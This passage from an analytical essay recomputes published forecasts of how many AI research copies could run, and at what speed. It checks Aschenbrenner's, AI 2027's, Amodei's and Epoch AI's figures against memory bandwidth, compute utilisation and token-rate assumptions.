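Aschenbrenner also wants researchers who think much faster than people. An owner can speed up a model by spreading it over more chips, so that each chip does a smaller part of each calculation, but the chips then work less efficiently.

Steinhardt worked out how much efficiency the owner loses. Each chip holds a square block of the model's parameters and applies it to a batch of requests. Suppose the owner shrinks both the batch and each side of the block by a factor of k. Each chip then has k³ times less arithmetic to do per step but works at 1/k of its former efficiency, so it finishes k² times sooner. The model now occupies k² times as many chips, and each set of chips serves 1/k as many copies, so the exchange rate is k³ ordinary copies for one fast one.

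Aschenbrenner assumes that copies start at about five times human speed, "based on, say, GPT-4 speed on release". To reach 100 times human speed, they must run 20 times faster, so k is about 4.5 and k³ about 89. He rounds k to 5 and concludes that the chips could run about a million copies at 100 times human speed.

That doesn't follow from his earlier footnote. At five times human speed, 100 million human-equivalents are only 20 million copies. Dividing those by 89 leaves about 220,000, or about 450,000 if he also uses the chips he had reserved for experiments. He gets a million only by starting with 100 million copies that already run at five times human speed, which is 500 million human-equivalents, five times what he had calculated. His million copies at 100 times human speed also add up to 100 million human-equivalents, the same total he started with, although trading copies for speed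 should have cut the total by more than three quarters.

The starting speed is also open to question. In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, Steinhardt reports that GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute in April 2023. That is five times human speed only if people think at 100 tokens a minute. By Steinhardt's own rate for human thinking, GPT-4 was about as fast as a person, and the researchers Aschenbrenner describes as 100 times human speed would be only 20 times as fast. But GPT-4 Turbo, the model whose price Aschenbrenner used, was faster than the original. A commenter on the same piece reports that a preview version ran at about 1,200 tokens a minute, after briefly running at around 3,000. Starting from 1,200, the same trade leaves about 350,000 copies.

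Running fewer copies at higher speed may also lose less total output than Aschenbrenner assumes. One hundred times his human rate is 167 tokens a second, or six milliseconds per token. Steinhardt estimated that a cluster of A100s could complete a forward pass of Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, in about 0.7 milliseconds while keeping the chips reasonably busy. The k³ penalty applies only to speeds beyond that point. A well-arranged cluster might therefore run a million copies at 100 times human speed with little loss, which would make Aschenbrenner's figure about right, though for a reason he doesn't give. Newer chips would leave less room for such speedups. Steinhardt put the H100's equivalent speed limit at about a twelfth of the A100's, because its arithmetic has improved much more than its memory. Long documents also make it harder to keep any chip busy.

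### What Aschenbrenner calculates and what he expects

The 100 million human-equivalents and the million fast copies come from calculations, but Aschenbrenner gives none for his later expectation of 100 million researchers at 100 times human speed, which would be 10 billion human-equivalents. He reasons from one example. A year after the original GPT-4's release, Gemini 1.5 Flash was about ten times faster and did similarly well on reasoning tests. He thinks that if a few hundred human researchers could manage that in a year, automated researchers would very quickly find a 10-fold or 100-fold speed-up.

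Aschenbrenner also writes that "the exact numbers don't matter that much, beyond a simple plausibility demonstration". He's right as far as his main argument goes. He guesses that a lab might need thousands of researchers in four years' time to keep algorithms improving at their current rate, and even 1.5 million human-equivalents would be far more than that. He doesn't expect progress to rise in proportion to the workforce, since experiments need chips too. He predicts that a million times more research effort would make progress only about ten times as fast.

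If Aschenbrenner's argument works equally well with 1.5 million researchers, it gives no reason to believe in 100 million. The number is an illustration, and people who quote it as a forecast treat it as more precise than he claims it is. He does need a large number to answer one objection. Some economists would say that ideas get harder to find, so a burst of automated research might soon fizzle out. Part of his reply is that going from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would probably carry progress a long way even with diminishing returns. With a workforce 50 times smaller, the burst would end sooner.

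## Recovering a count from chips and memory: the research copies in AI 2027

Aschenbrenner used a price to estimate how many tokens a chip could produce. Romeo Dean, one of the five people who wrote AI 2027, started from the chip itself in *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, so its speed depends on how much data it can fetch per second and how much the model requires. Dean gave enough of his inputs for a reader to reproduce his results closely.

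### The copies in the scenario

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In March 2027 OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which codes better than the best human, and runs 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed. By June it has 250,000 copies. In September it develops Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so the copies do a year of work every week. Multiplying copies by speed gives 6 million human-equivalents in March and about 15 million in September.

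All of these copies do AI research inside OpenBrain. The company keeps Agent-3 to itself and in July releases Agent-3-mini, a weaker model that costs a tenth as much. The scenario gives no count of the copies that serve customers, or of the copies of the older Agent-2 that fill three huge datacentres in March, producing training data. Dean's budget for the first quarter of 2027 allocates 6% of the company's computing power to the researchers, 27% to generating data, 20% to serving customers and 3% to monitoring other models. All four uses consist of running models, so a count of everything OpenBrain runs would cover about nine times as much computing power as a count of the researchers alone.

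AI 2027 assumes that a person thinks at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second, which is eight times the rate Aschenbrenner took from his internal monologue. This assumption affects the speed multiple but not the number of copies. At Aschenbrenner's rate, the March copies would be 240 times as fast as a person.

The scenario's rate of four copies to one top human coder is uncertain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also posted it on the Alignment Forum, with a footnote that equates about eight copies with one coder. Both versions have 200,000 copies in March, but the footnote's rate would make them equivalent to 25,000 coders instead of 50,000.

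### OpenBrain's chips and the 6% share

Dean estimated that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and manufacturers to make 1.65 times as many. Fast memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processor, would limit production. He also expected the leading company's share of the world's chips to rise from about 5% to between 15% and 20%. That gives OpenBrain an average of 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the last. The forecast was on course at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents then, and Dean's figures implied 1.6 million for the leader.

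Another footnote in the forum post gives OpenBrain 100 million H100-equivalents in September 2027. Dean puts the company at 12 million in the third quarter and expects the whole world to reach 100 million only in December. Using the footnote's figure as the compute pool would therefore give about eight times too many copies.

The research copies get 6% of the company's computing power throughout 2027, up from about 1% at OpenAI in 2024, when employees were mostly trying out new models before release. Dean keeps the share at 6% because a higher one would leave the company with plenty of research labour but too few chips for experiments. In his budget, the experiments' share rises from 14% to 35% during the year. The same shortage limits progress in the scenario itself, where Agent-4's 15 million human-equivalents speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because the company can't test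 ideas fast enough.

This is a good reason to keep the share low, but it doesn't justify 6% specifically. Dean calls his whole breakdown of the company's computing power a best guess, and in his summary he gives 5–10% for running the AI researchers. At 10%, the first quarter's chips would run 500,000 copies instead of 300,000, at the same speed.

He gives the model 10 trillion parameters in early 2027. He started from an estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o and multiplied it by the square root of 1,000, because OpenBrain trains its model with about 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. That comes to 6.3 trillion, so he seems to have rounded up generously. He expects the AI researchers to find much more efficient algorithms, shrinking the model to 2 trillion parameters by the end of the year even as it goes from matching a typical human researcher to vastly surpassing every human researcher.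 As evidence that this is possible, he estimates that the human brain has the equivalent of about 1 trillion parameters.

The last two rows of this table come from multiplying Dean's figures and using the scenario's 10 words a second. The rest are his.

| 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's computing power, in H100-equivalents | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |
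| 6% for research copies, as Dean rounds it | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Specialised chips that supply it | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Model size, in parameters | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 69 million | 116 million | 180 million | 258 million |
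| Human-equivalents | 5.2 million | 8.7 million | 13.5 million | 19.4 million |

The scenario has fewer, faster copies than the table, but its 6 million human-equivalents in March and 15 million in September are within about 15% of Dean's figures for those quarters. Dean expected the company to strike a roughly even balance between more copies and faster ones, but he called this a naive speculation.

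Dean assumed that OpenBrain would design its own specialised chip for running models, with 100 times the H100's computing power and 200 times its memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move out of memory each second. The chip would move 720 terabytes a second, hold 17.8 terabytes and cost about $600,000, so the 4,000 in the first quarter would cost $2.4 billion. Dean pointed to early signs that companies wanted such chips, including OpenAI's plans in 2025 to design one. But he also expected AI to automate the design work during 2027, and a chip designed that year would come too late for thousands of them to be running by March.

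### How memory limits the number of copies

A chip that can read 720 terabytes a second, and must read 5 terabytes of parameters for every token, can produce at most 144 tokens a second for a single copy. The operator can get far more tokens from the chip by letting a batch of copies share each reading of the parameters, as in Steinhardt's A100 example.

The copies can't share everything, though. As a model works, it stores intermediate results for each token it has read or written, so that it doesn't need to process the whole text again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Each copy has its own, because each is working on a different text, and the chip has to read all of them at every step. Hence:

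Tokens per second for each copy = memory bandwidth ÷ (size of the parameters + number of copies in the batch × working memory per copy)

Dean assumes that each copy has an average of 20,000 tokens in its context, or about 15,000 words. For each token, the model stores two sets of 50,000 numbers in each of its 250 layers, and each number takes up half a byte. That would require 250 gigabytes per copy, but a standard technique, grouped-query attention, reduces it to 25 gigabytes.

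He then works out two extremes for 1,000 chips:

- **Many slow copies.** Each chip holds the whole model and serves 440 copies. It reads 5 terabytes of parameters and 11 of working memory at each step, so the copies write 45 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies.
- **Few fast copies.** Ten chips share the model and serve only 10 copies. They read about 5.3 terabytes at each step and have ten times the bandwidth, so the copies write about 1,350 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips run 1,000 copies.

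The fast copies run 30 times as fast as the slow ones, and the company gives up 440 slow copies for each fast one. Total output falls from 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Under Steinhardt's rule for trading copies against speed, the company would have given up only about 164 slow copies for each fast one.

Dean doesn't show the calculation for the points between these extremes, including the ones in his table, but they are easy to reconstruct. For the first quarter, suppose that four chips share each loaded model and serve 300 copies:

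1. The model's 10 trillion parameters take up half a byte each, or 5 terabytes.
2. The 300 copies need 25 gigabytes of working memory each, or 7.5 terabytes.
3. The chips therefore read 12.5 terabytes at every step.
4. Four chips together read 2,880 terabytes a second, which is enough for 230 steps.
5. Each step produces one token for every copy, so each copy writes 230 tokens a second.
6. The company has 4,000 chips, or 1,000 groups of four, and runs 300,000 copies.

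Both numbers match Dean's. With six chips to a group instead of four, the same formula gives 288, 364 and 432 tokens a second for the other three quarters, where Dean has 290, 360 and 430. He may have arranged the chips differently, but his table follows from his inputs. The reconstruction also requires each copy to still need 25 gigabytes after the model has shrunk to a fifth of its size.

The calculation assumes that data moves between the chips in a group fast enough that it never delays the work. Dean says he didn't fully account for such delays, though he was fairly confident that they wouldn't change the results much. He also gives two inconsistent figures for his chip's memory. His specification lists 17.8 terabytes, but he describes the memory as 360 stacks of 24 gigabytes, which comes to 8.6 terabytes, about half as much. A group of four chips could hold the model and 300 copies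 with either figure, but a single chip could hold the model and 440 copies only with the larger one.

The length of text matters more than either of these. A researcher working through a large codebase or a stack of papers may need far more than 15,000 words in view. With 100,000 tokens, each copy would need 125 gigabytes of working memory, and the groups of four would read 42.5 terabytes at each step. The same 300,000 copies would then each write 68 tokens a second, about five times human speed instead of 17 times.

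### Whether the chips could do the arithmetic

Dean treats memory bandwidth as the limit on speed and doesn't check whether the chips have enough computing power for the result. Bandwidth usually is the limit when a chip serves only a few requests at a time. But the copies in a batch share each read of the parameters, while every copy adds its own calculations, so computing power can become the tighter limit in a large batch.

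A model with 10 trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token. The first-quarter copies run at 69 million tokens a second in total, so they need 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is about three and a half times the 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s that their chips, equivalent to 400,000 H100s, perform at 16-bit precision.

The chips have enough computing power for this many copies because Dean runs the model at 4-bit (half-byte) precision, and chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. If each halving of the length doubles the speed, the chips can perform 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the copies need 86% of that. The same calculation gives 97%, 56% and 26% for the other three quarters.

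No company could expect to get 86% of its chips' peak speed while generating text, let alone 97%. Dean assumed 10% for the models OpenAI served to customers in 2024, where he thought requests were hard to batch. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI in 2025 went up to 30%. The check also leaves out two kinds of work. Looking back over the 20,000 tokens in view would add about 5% to the arithmetic, pushing the second quarter past 100% of peak speed. Copies also have to read the papers, code and results that other copies produce, and reading a long document takes a lot of arithmetic.

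At 30% of peak, the first quarter's chips would produce 24 million tokens a second instead of 69 million. OpenBrain could run about 104,000 copies at the speed Dean gives, or 300,000 at 80 tokens a second. At either speed, it would have 1.8 million human-equivalents rather than 5.2 million.

AI 2027's own figure for March leaves even less spare computing capacity. Thirty times 10 words a second is about 400 tokens a second, and 200,000 copies at that speed would need every operation the chips can perform. If AI 2027 counted a word as one token, the copies would write 300 tokens a second and need 75% of the chips' capacity.

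A mixture-of-experts model could avoid most of the problem. Each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the model needs less arithmetic for its size. Dean measures size in "dense-equivalent" parameters, meaning that a model costs as much to run as an ordinary one of that size. One of his examples has 20 trillion total parameters, uses 2.5 trillion of them for each token, and counts as 10 trillion. It would need only a quarter of the arithmetic of an ordinary 10-trillion-parameter model. But different copies in a batch of 300 would use different parts of the model, so the chips would have to read nearly all 20 trillion parameters at each step. The memory formula implies that the copies would slow from 230 to about 165 tokens a second while using only about 15% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. With this design OpenBrain would have 3.7 million human-equivalents, which seems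 more realistic than Dean's 5.2 million if his other inputs are right.

His table labels the models as 8-bit, although his calculation uses 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the parameters and working memory would take up twice as much space, and each copy would write 115 tokens a second. The chips' peak speed would also halve, so the copies would still need 86% of it.

The copies need a smaller share of the chips' peak later in the year because the model shrinks. By the last quarter they need 26%, which a well-run company might achieve. But that assumes the superintelligent model has a fifth as many parameters as the earlier model that could out-code people. If the model stayed at 10 trillion parameters, the last quarter's throughput would need 129% of the chips' peak, so OpenBrain couldn't run those copies at that speed.

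### A million copies or 600,000

*Compute Forecast* gives two different counts for the end of 2027. In the summary, Dean expects the leading company to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. His table for the last quarter has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is about 320 words a second, or 32 times human speed. In human-equivalents, the summary gives 50 million and the table 19 million. The table fits the overview on AI 2027's *Research* page, which refers to "hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants by 2027".

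The summary's figure is impossible if each copy needs 25 gigabytes of working memory. A million copies would need 25,000 terabytes, which the 10,000 chips could read only 288 times a second. Even if the chips never had to read the model's parameters, each copy would write only 288 tokens a second, less than half of the 667 needed for 500 words a second.

Running a million copies at 50 times human speed becomes possible if the working memory shrinks along with the model. A smaller model usually has fewer layers and stores fewer numbers in each. If both fell in proportion as the model went from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion, each copy would need about 8.5 gigabytes. Each group of five chips could then serve 500 copies at about 680 tokens a second, slightly more than 50 times human speed. That would take about two thirds of the chips' 4-bit peak, so the objection about arithmetic would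 apply again. Dean doesn't explain the difference between his two figures, and he may have written them at different stages of the work. The table's figure is safer to quote because it follows from inputs he published and would put less load on the chips.

### Revisions since April 2025

Since they published the scenario, Kokotajlo and his co-authors have repeatedly revised their forecasts of when each kind of AI will arrive. The scenario's page now has notes from July, November and December 2025 about the arrival of superhuman coders and AGI, but it still gives 200,000, 250,000 and 300,000 copies at the original speeds.

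One edit does change an input, the size of Agent-2. In the original text, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 as a file of about 2.5 terabytes with 5 trillion parameters. The current text makes the file about 3 terabytes and gives no parameter count. At 4-bit precision, 3 terabytes would hold 6 trillion parameters, close to the 6.3 trillion that Dean's scaling rule gives and well below the 10 trillion he used. With 6.3 trillion parameters, the first quarter's 300,000 copies would write 270 tokens a second instead of 230 and need 64% of the chips' peak instead of 86%. AI 2027 still gives the original copy counts.

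In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague judged that AI had progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at 75% of that pace, a company would automate its coding in mid-2027 instead of March. They did not publish new counts or speeds for the copies. A delay of a few months would probably raise the number of copies at that milestone, since Dean projects that the company's computing power will grow by about a third each quarter. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published before that update, describes the group's recommended course, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It therefore doesn't replace the earlier forecast of how many copies a company would run if nobody intervened.

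## Working backwards when no calculation is published: Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Unlike Dean, who published nearly every input behind his copy counts, Amodei published almost none. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defines "powerful AI" by a list of properties, including the number of copies. He writes that a developer could run millions of instances of the model on the resources used to train it, a number that matched the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though it might have to wait for the physical world or for other software. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

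Amodei uses the training-budget method and names the compute pool, but he doesn't give its size, the length of the training run or the FLOP per token. His count is also imprecise, since he writes "millions" in one item of the list and "these million copies" in the next. His wording covers a 90-fold range, from 10 million human-equivalents (one million copies at ten times human speed) to 900 million (nine million copies at 100 times).

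### What "10 to 100 times human speed" measures

Amodei explains only one of his inputs, speed. In a footnote, he writes that the AI systems of 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in maybe 20 seconds, which he puts at 10 to 100 times human speed. Larger models tend to run more slowly, but better chips speed them up, and he thought the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far.

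Amodei compares the model with a person reading and writing, whereas Davidson, Steinhardt and AI 2027 compare it with a person thinking. A page of 500 words is about 670 tokens, so a model that writes it in 20 seconds produces 33 tokens a second. For that to be 10 to 100 times human speed, a person must take between 3 and 33 minutes to write the page. But if a person thinks at 10 tokens a second, as Davidson assumed, the same model is only about three times as fast. At Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute, it is 20 times as fast.

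The better comparison depends on how much the model writes before it produces the page. A person who spends ten minutes on a page does a lot of thinking that never reaches the paper, and a model that can write the page straight out doesn't need to do that thinking in words. But if the model writes ten pages of reasoning for each finished page, it takes 220 seconds instead of 20 and works at only about one to nine times human speed.

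Amodei doesn't expect results to grow in proportion to the workforce. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more helps little once the planes run out. In biology, cells take days to grow and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He therefore guesses that powerful AI would make the most important discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years, and he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. That forecast needs many copies, but whether they equal 10 million or 900 million humans doesn't seem to matter much.

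### Fifty million people, then 100 million

The 50 million in *The Adolescence of Technology* is fairly clearly an illustration. Amodei introduces the number by asking the reader to suppose that a literal country of geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027. He calls this an imperfect analogy and uses it to ask what a national security advisor should worry about.

Amodei gives two speeds for this country. He writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", so the country can take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. The range in his own definition starts at ten times human speed and stops short of hundreds. He may mean that the AI is only ten times faster once the time it spends waiting for people and machines to respond is included, but he doesn't explain.

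If the 50 million are separate copies, each working at ten times human speed, they equal 500 million human-equivalents. If the number already includes their speed, it could mean five million copies at ten times human speed, which would fit the "millions of instances" in the definition. The wording suggests separate copies, because Amodei describes the population first and then asks the reader to "imagine, further" that it has a time advantage.

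Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) doubled the number, describing "a virtual country of 100 million geniuses" that could put 10 million of them on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture, 10 million on weapons research, and so on. He was arguing that AI will probably become any nation's main source of military and economic power, and 100 million is a round number that is easy to divide among such tasks. He doesn't say how fast these geniuses work or why the number increased, so it also looks like an illustration.

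He gave more useful figures in an interview between the two essays, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026). Dwarkesh Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it expected a country of geniuses so soon, and Amodei replied that no such country existed yet. He estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and that this would roughly triple each year, to 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, perhaps 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. Each gigawatt costs about $10 billion to $15 billion a year. He was working these figures out in his head, but they can be used to check his counts.

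### The hardware that would make the figures true

When an author gives a count without its inputs, a reader can run the usual calculation in reverse:

FLOP/s required = copies × speed multiple × human token rate × FLOP per token

The result is the amount of useful computing power that must exist for the count to be correct. If nobody will have that much by the date in question, either the model must need less computing power to run than assumed or the count is too high. Amodei published none of the arithmetic that follows.

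Suppose that a developer spends 2 × 10^28 FLOP on training, in line with Dean's assumption of about 1,000 times GPT-4's computation, and that the run takes 100 days:

1. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the cluster sustains 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
2. A model with 10 trillion active parameters, Dean's size for early 2027, needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token.
3. The cluster can therefore produce about 116 million tokens a second.
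4. At a human rate of 10 tokens a second, that is 11.6 million human-equivalents, or one million copies at about 12 times human speed.

The calculation therefore supports the bottom of Amodei's 2024 range. If each copy instead writes at the 33 tokens a second implied by his footnote, the cluster runs 3.5 million copies, which matches his phrase "millions of instances". If utilisation fell from 40% in training to 10% in inference, the count would fall from 3.5 million to about 870,000.

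His other combinations need much more. The last column of this table gives the model size at which the example cluster would be enough.

| Copies and speed | Human-equivalents | Tokens per second | Computing power needed, as a multiple of the example cluster | Active parameters that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million at 10x | 10 million | 100 million | 0.9 | 11.6 trillion |
| 1 million at 100x | 100 million | 1 billion | 8.6 | 1.2 trillion |
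| 50 million at human speed | 50 million | 500 million | 4.3 | 2.3 trillion |
| 50 million at 10x | 500 million | 5 billion | 43 | 230 billion |
| 50 million at 100x | 5 billion | 50 billion | 430 | 23 billion |
| 100 million at human speed | 100 million | 1 billion | 8.6 | 1.2 trillion |

The table understates how much hardware the faster copies need. At 100 times human speed, each copy has to write 1,000 tokens a second. Dean's fastest arrangement reached 1,350, but its total output was about a fifteenth of what the same chips produced with many slow copies. A million copies at 100 times human speed would therefore probably need well over 8.6 times the cluster.

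Fifty million copies at ten times human speed would need 10^23 FLOP/s. That would take 100 million H100-equivalents running at full rated speed, which is all the computing power Dean expected the world to have at the end of 2027. At 40% utilisation, it would take 250 million.

These totals can also be converted into gigawatts. *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the company's finances by the investor site Augment, lists more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts for Colossus 1, a datacentre in Memphis that Anthropic rents. If each chip counts as one H100, a gigawatt powers about 730,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster would then draw about 8 gigawatts, a fifth to a quarter of what Amodei expected the whole industry to build in 2027. That is a lot for one company's training run, though newer chips would need less power for the same work.

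The 50 million fast copies would draw about 340 gigawatts, more than Amodei's guess for the industry in 2029, and would cost $3.4 trillion to $5.1 trillion a year at his prices. He told Patel that he couldn't commit even to buying $1 trillion of computing power a year starting at the end of 2027, because Anthropic would go bankrupt if its revenue were only $800 billion. So he isn't planning to buy the hardware to run 50 million copies of a model this large at that speed.

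The example cluster could run all 50 million copies at ten times human speed if the model were much smaller, with 230 billion active parameters, which is not far above Dean's estimate for GPT-4o. But if the training budget stays at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a model that small must have trained on about 14 quadrillion tokens. That is several hundred times the text on the internet, going by Aschenbrenner's comparison, so the model would have to generate nearly all of it itself.

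A less extreme choice is the 2 trillion parameters that Dean expected by the end of 2027. The same cluster could then support 58 million human-equivalents, which would make the 2024 and January 2026 figures agree if the 50 million people are human-equivalents and not copies. This doesn't show that Amodei got his number this way, because many other combinations of chips, model size and human token rate also give about 50 million. Working backwards shows what a figure would require and can rule it out for a given year, but it can't show which inputs Amodei used, and he may never have chosen any.

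Memory could lower the count further. Amodei told Patel that a model might not need to learn on the job as an employee does, because it can read a million tokens of background at once, which would take a person days or weeks. He said the difficulty is storing the KV cache. Dean allowed 25 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens, so a million tokens would take 1.25 terabytes. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster would need 5.8 million H100s to sustain its training speed. With 80 gigabytes each, they could hold the caches for only about 370,000 such copies, even with no memory set aside for the model itself. Running a million copies, each with a million tokens of context, would require a more compact cache or more memory.

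### How readers took the number

Several readers repeated the figures with few of Amodei's qualifications. e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision* quotes the 2024 definition but cuts the reference to cluster sizes in 2027 and the warning that the physical world may slow the AI down, leaving only the count and the speed. Hagens, in *A Country of Geniuses*, treats the 50 million as a useful metaphor, which is closer to how Amodei presents it.

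One reader of the January essay thought the country was suspiciously small and asked why the danger should arrive at exactly that size. The reader argued that humanity could plausibly survive the threat from a population of 50 million at ten times human speed, whereas 50 trillion minds in the asteroid belt, thinking 10,000 times as fast as people, would make humanity irrelevant. Running the larger population on the same 10-trillion-parameter model would take about a billion times the computing power Dean expected the whole world to have at the end of 2027, so it could only describe a much later period. Other readers replied that the world would have to get through something like Amodei's scenario first.

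Others thought millions of copies, or tens of millions at most, was about right for AI that arrives soon, because the industry wouldn't have had time to build more chips. Another reader pointed out that in both of AI 2027's endings, about 400,000 copies thinking at 79 times human speed are enough to solve alignment, the problem of making a new AI pursue the goals its makers intend. That comes to about 32 million human-equivalents, fewer than Amodei's 50 million people even if they work only at human speed.

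Patel was more doubtful about how capable the geniuses would be than about how many there would be. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a country of actual human geniuses in a datacentre, but he suspected that Amodei meant something different by "country of geniuses". Human geniuses, he argued, could start their own companies or do AI research if no customer wanted to hire them. Amodei replied that customers and regulators would take time to adapt, so the trillions in revenue might arrive a year or two after the geniuses did, or conceivably five years after. A company that bought the chips too early could go bankrupt before the revenue arrived.

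## Checking against hardware that exists: Epoch AI's count for OpenAI

Amodei and Dean both counted copies on chips that nobody had installed yet. In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million AI workers on the chips it already had, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They counted only tasks that AI could already do. They made two estimates of OpenAI's daily tokens and two of the tokens per worker.

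### Two routes to 19 trillion tokens a day

One way to estimate OpenAI's daily token capacity is to start from its chips. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimated that 44% of them, or 480,000, ran models for users. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, so these chips could perform about 8 × 10^25 operations a day at full speed. With utilisation between 5% and 30%, Epoch put the useful total at around 10^25, or about 12% of the maximum. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-5's size, so Epoch guessed that it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token and therefore needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing the useful daily total by the FLOP per token gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch reports as 10 to 100 trillion.

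The other method starts from the number of messages people sent. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would have reached about 4 billion a day by September. If a message averages 4,000 tokens and outside developers add a quarter to ChatGPT's traffic, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch combined the two and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. The agreement between such different kinds of evidence is only somewhat reassuring, because the range from the chips is so wide that almost any plausible amount of traffic would have fallen inside it. Epoch also compared its result with the 980 trillion tokens a month that Google reported in July 2025, which is about 32 trillion a day (Epoch writes 35 trillion). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) adds that Google's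 totals very likely include the tokens its models read as well as those they write, so Google may not be counting the same thing.

The message count measures tokens that OpenAI's customers were already using. To put all 7 million AI workers on other jobs, OpenAI would have had to stop answering ChatGPT users.

### From tokens to workers

To convert tokens into workers, Epoch first used the same thinking speed as Steinhardt, 380 words a minute. A person thinking at that speed for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would match 80 million workers.

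It then tried converting tokens into workers based on finished work. METR, a research group, measures how long a task AI agents can complete by giving them software problems and recording how long people take to solve the same problems. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

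The thinking-speed conversion assumes that a token from GPT-5 accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. GPT-5's token count on METR's tasks includes everything it generated to finish them, including plans, commands and wrong turns. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, so GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person on these tasks. The ratio could be reversed for other work. Epoch gives the example of translation, where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

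Epoch's estimate of 7 million is close to the middle of the task-based range, so METR's results affect it much more than the speed of thought does. The estimate implies 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, or 94 tokens a second over an eight-hour day. That is seven times the rate in AI 2027 and 56 times Aschenbrenner's. At AI 2027's rate, the same chips would supply about 50 million eight-hour workers. Epoch's 7 million eight-hour workers equal 2.3 million human-equivalents.

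Epoch AI contrasts its result with counts based on the human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would match only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times as large. In human-equivalents, the gap is about 20-fold. On Epoch AI's figures, one human-equivalent of GPT-5 therefore takes about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a twentieth of the estimate for a brain, though a brain can do many jobs that GPT-5 can't.

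### What one task costs in tokens

Better data on tokens per task appeared in 2026, and they make the conversion look less reliable. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 real software problems four times each. For the same model on the same problem, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the models devoted more of their effort to reopening and re-editing the same files.

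Token use also correlates only weakly with human working time. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of just 0.32 between the tokens used on each problem and experts' estimates of how long it would take a professional developer. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A single rate of tokens per human hour may still work as an average over many tasks, but the average depends on the model. Epoch based its count on GPT-5, which uses unusually few tokens. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more per problem.

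The result also depends on which tokens one counts. An agent reads far more than it writes, because the model receives the whole history of the job again at each step. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) measured this on small coding tasks, with and without a file of instructions for the agent. Without the file, an average run wrote 5,745 tokens and read 353,010, but 328,877 of the tokens it read were cached and didn't need a new forward pass. The run therefore used about 5,700 tokens if one counts only those written, 30,000 if one adds the uncached tokens it read, and 359,000 if one counts them all. Adding the file of instructions cut the tokens written by a fifth.

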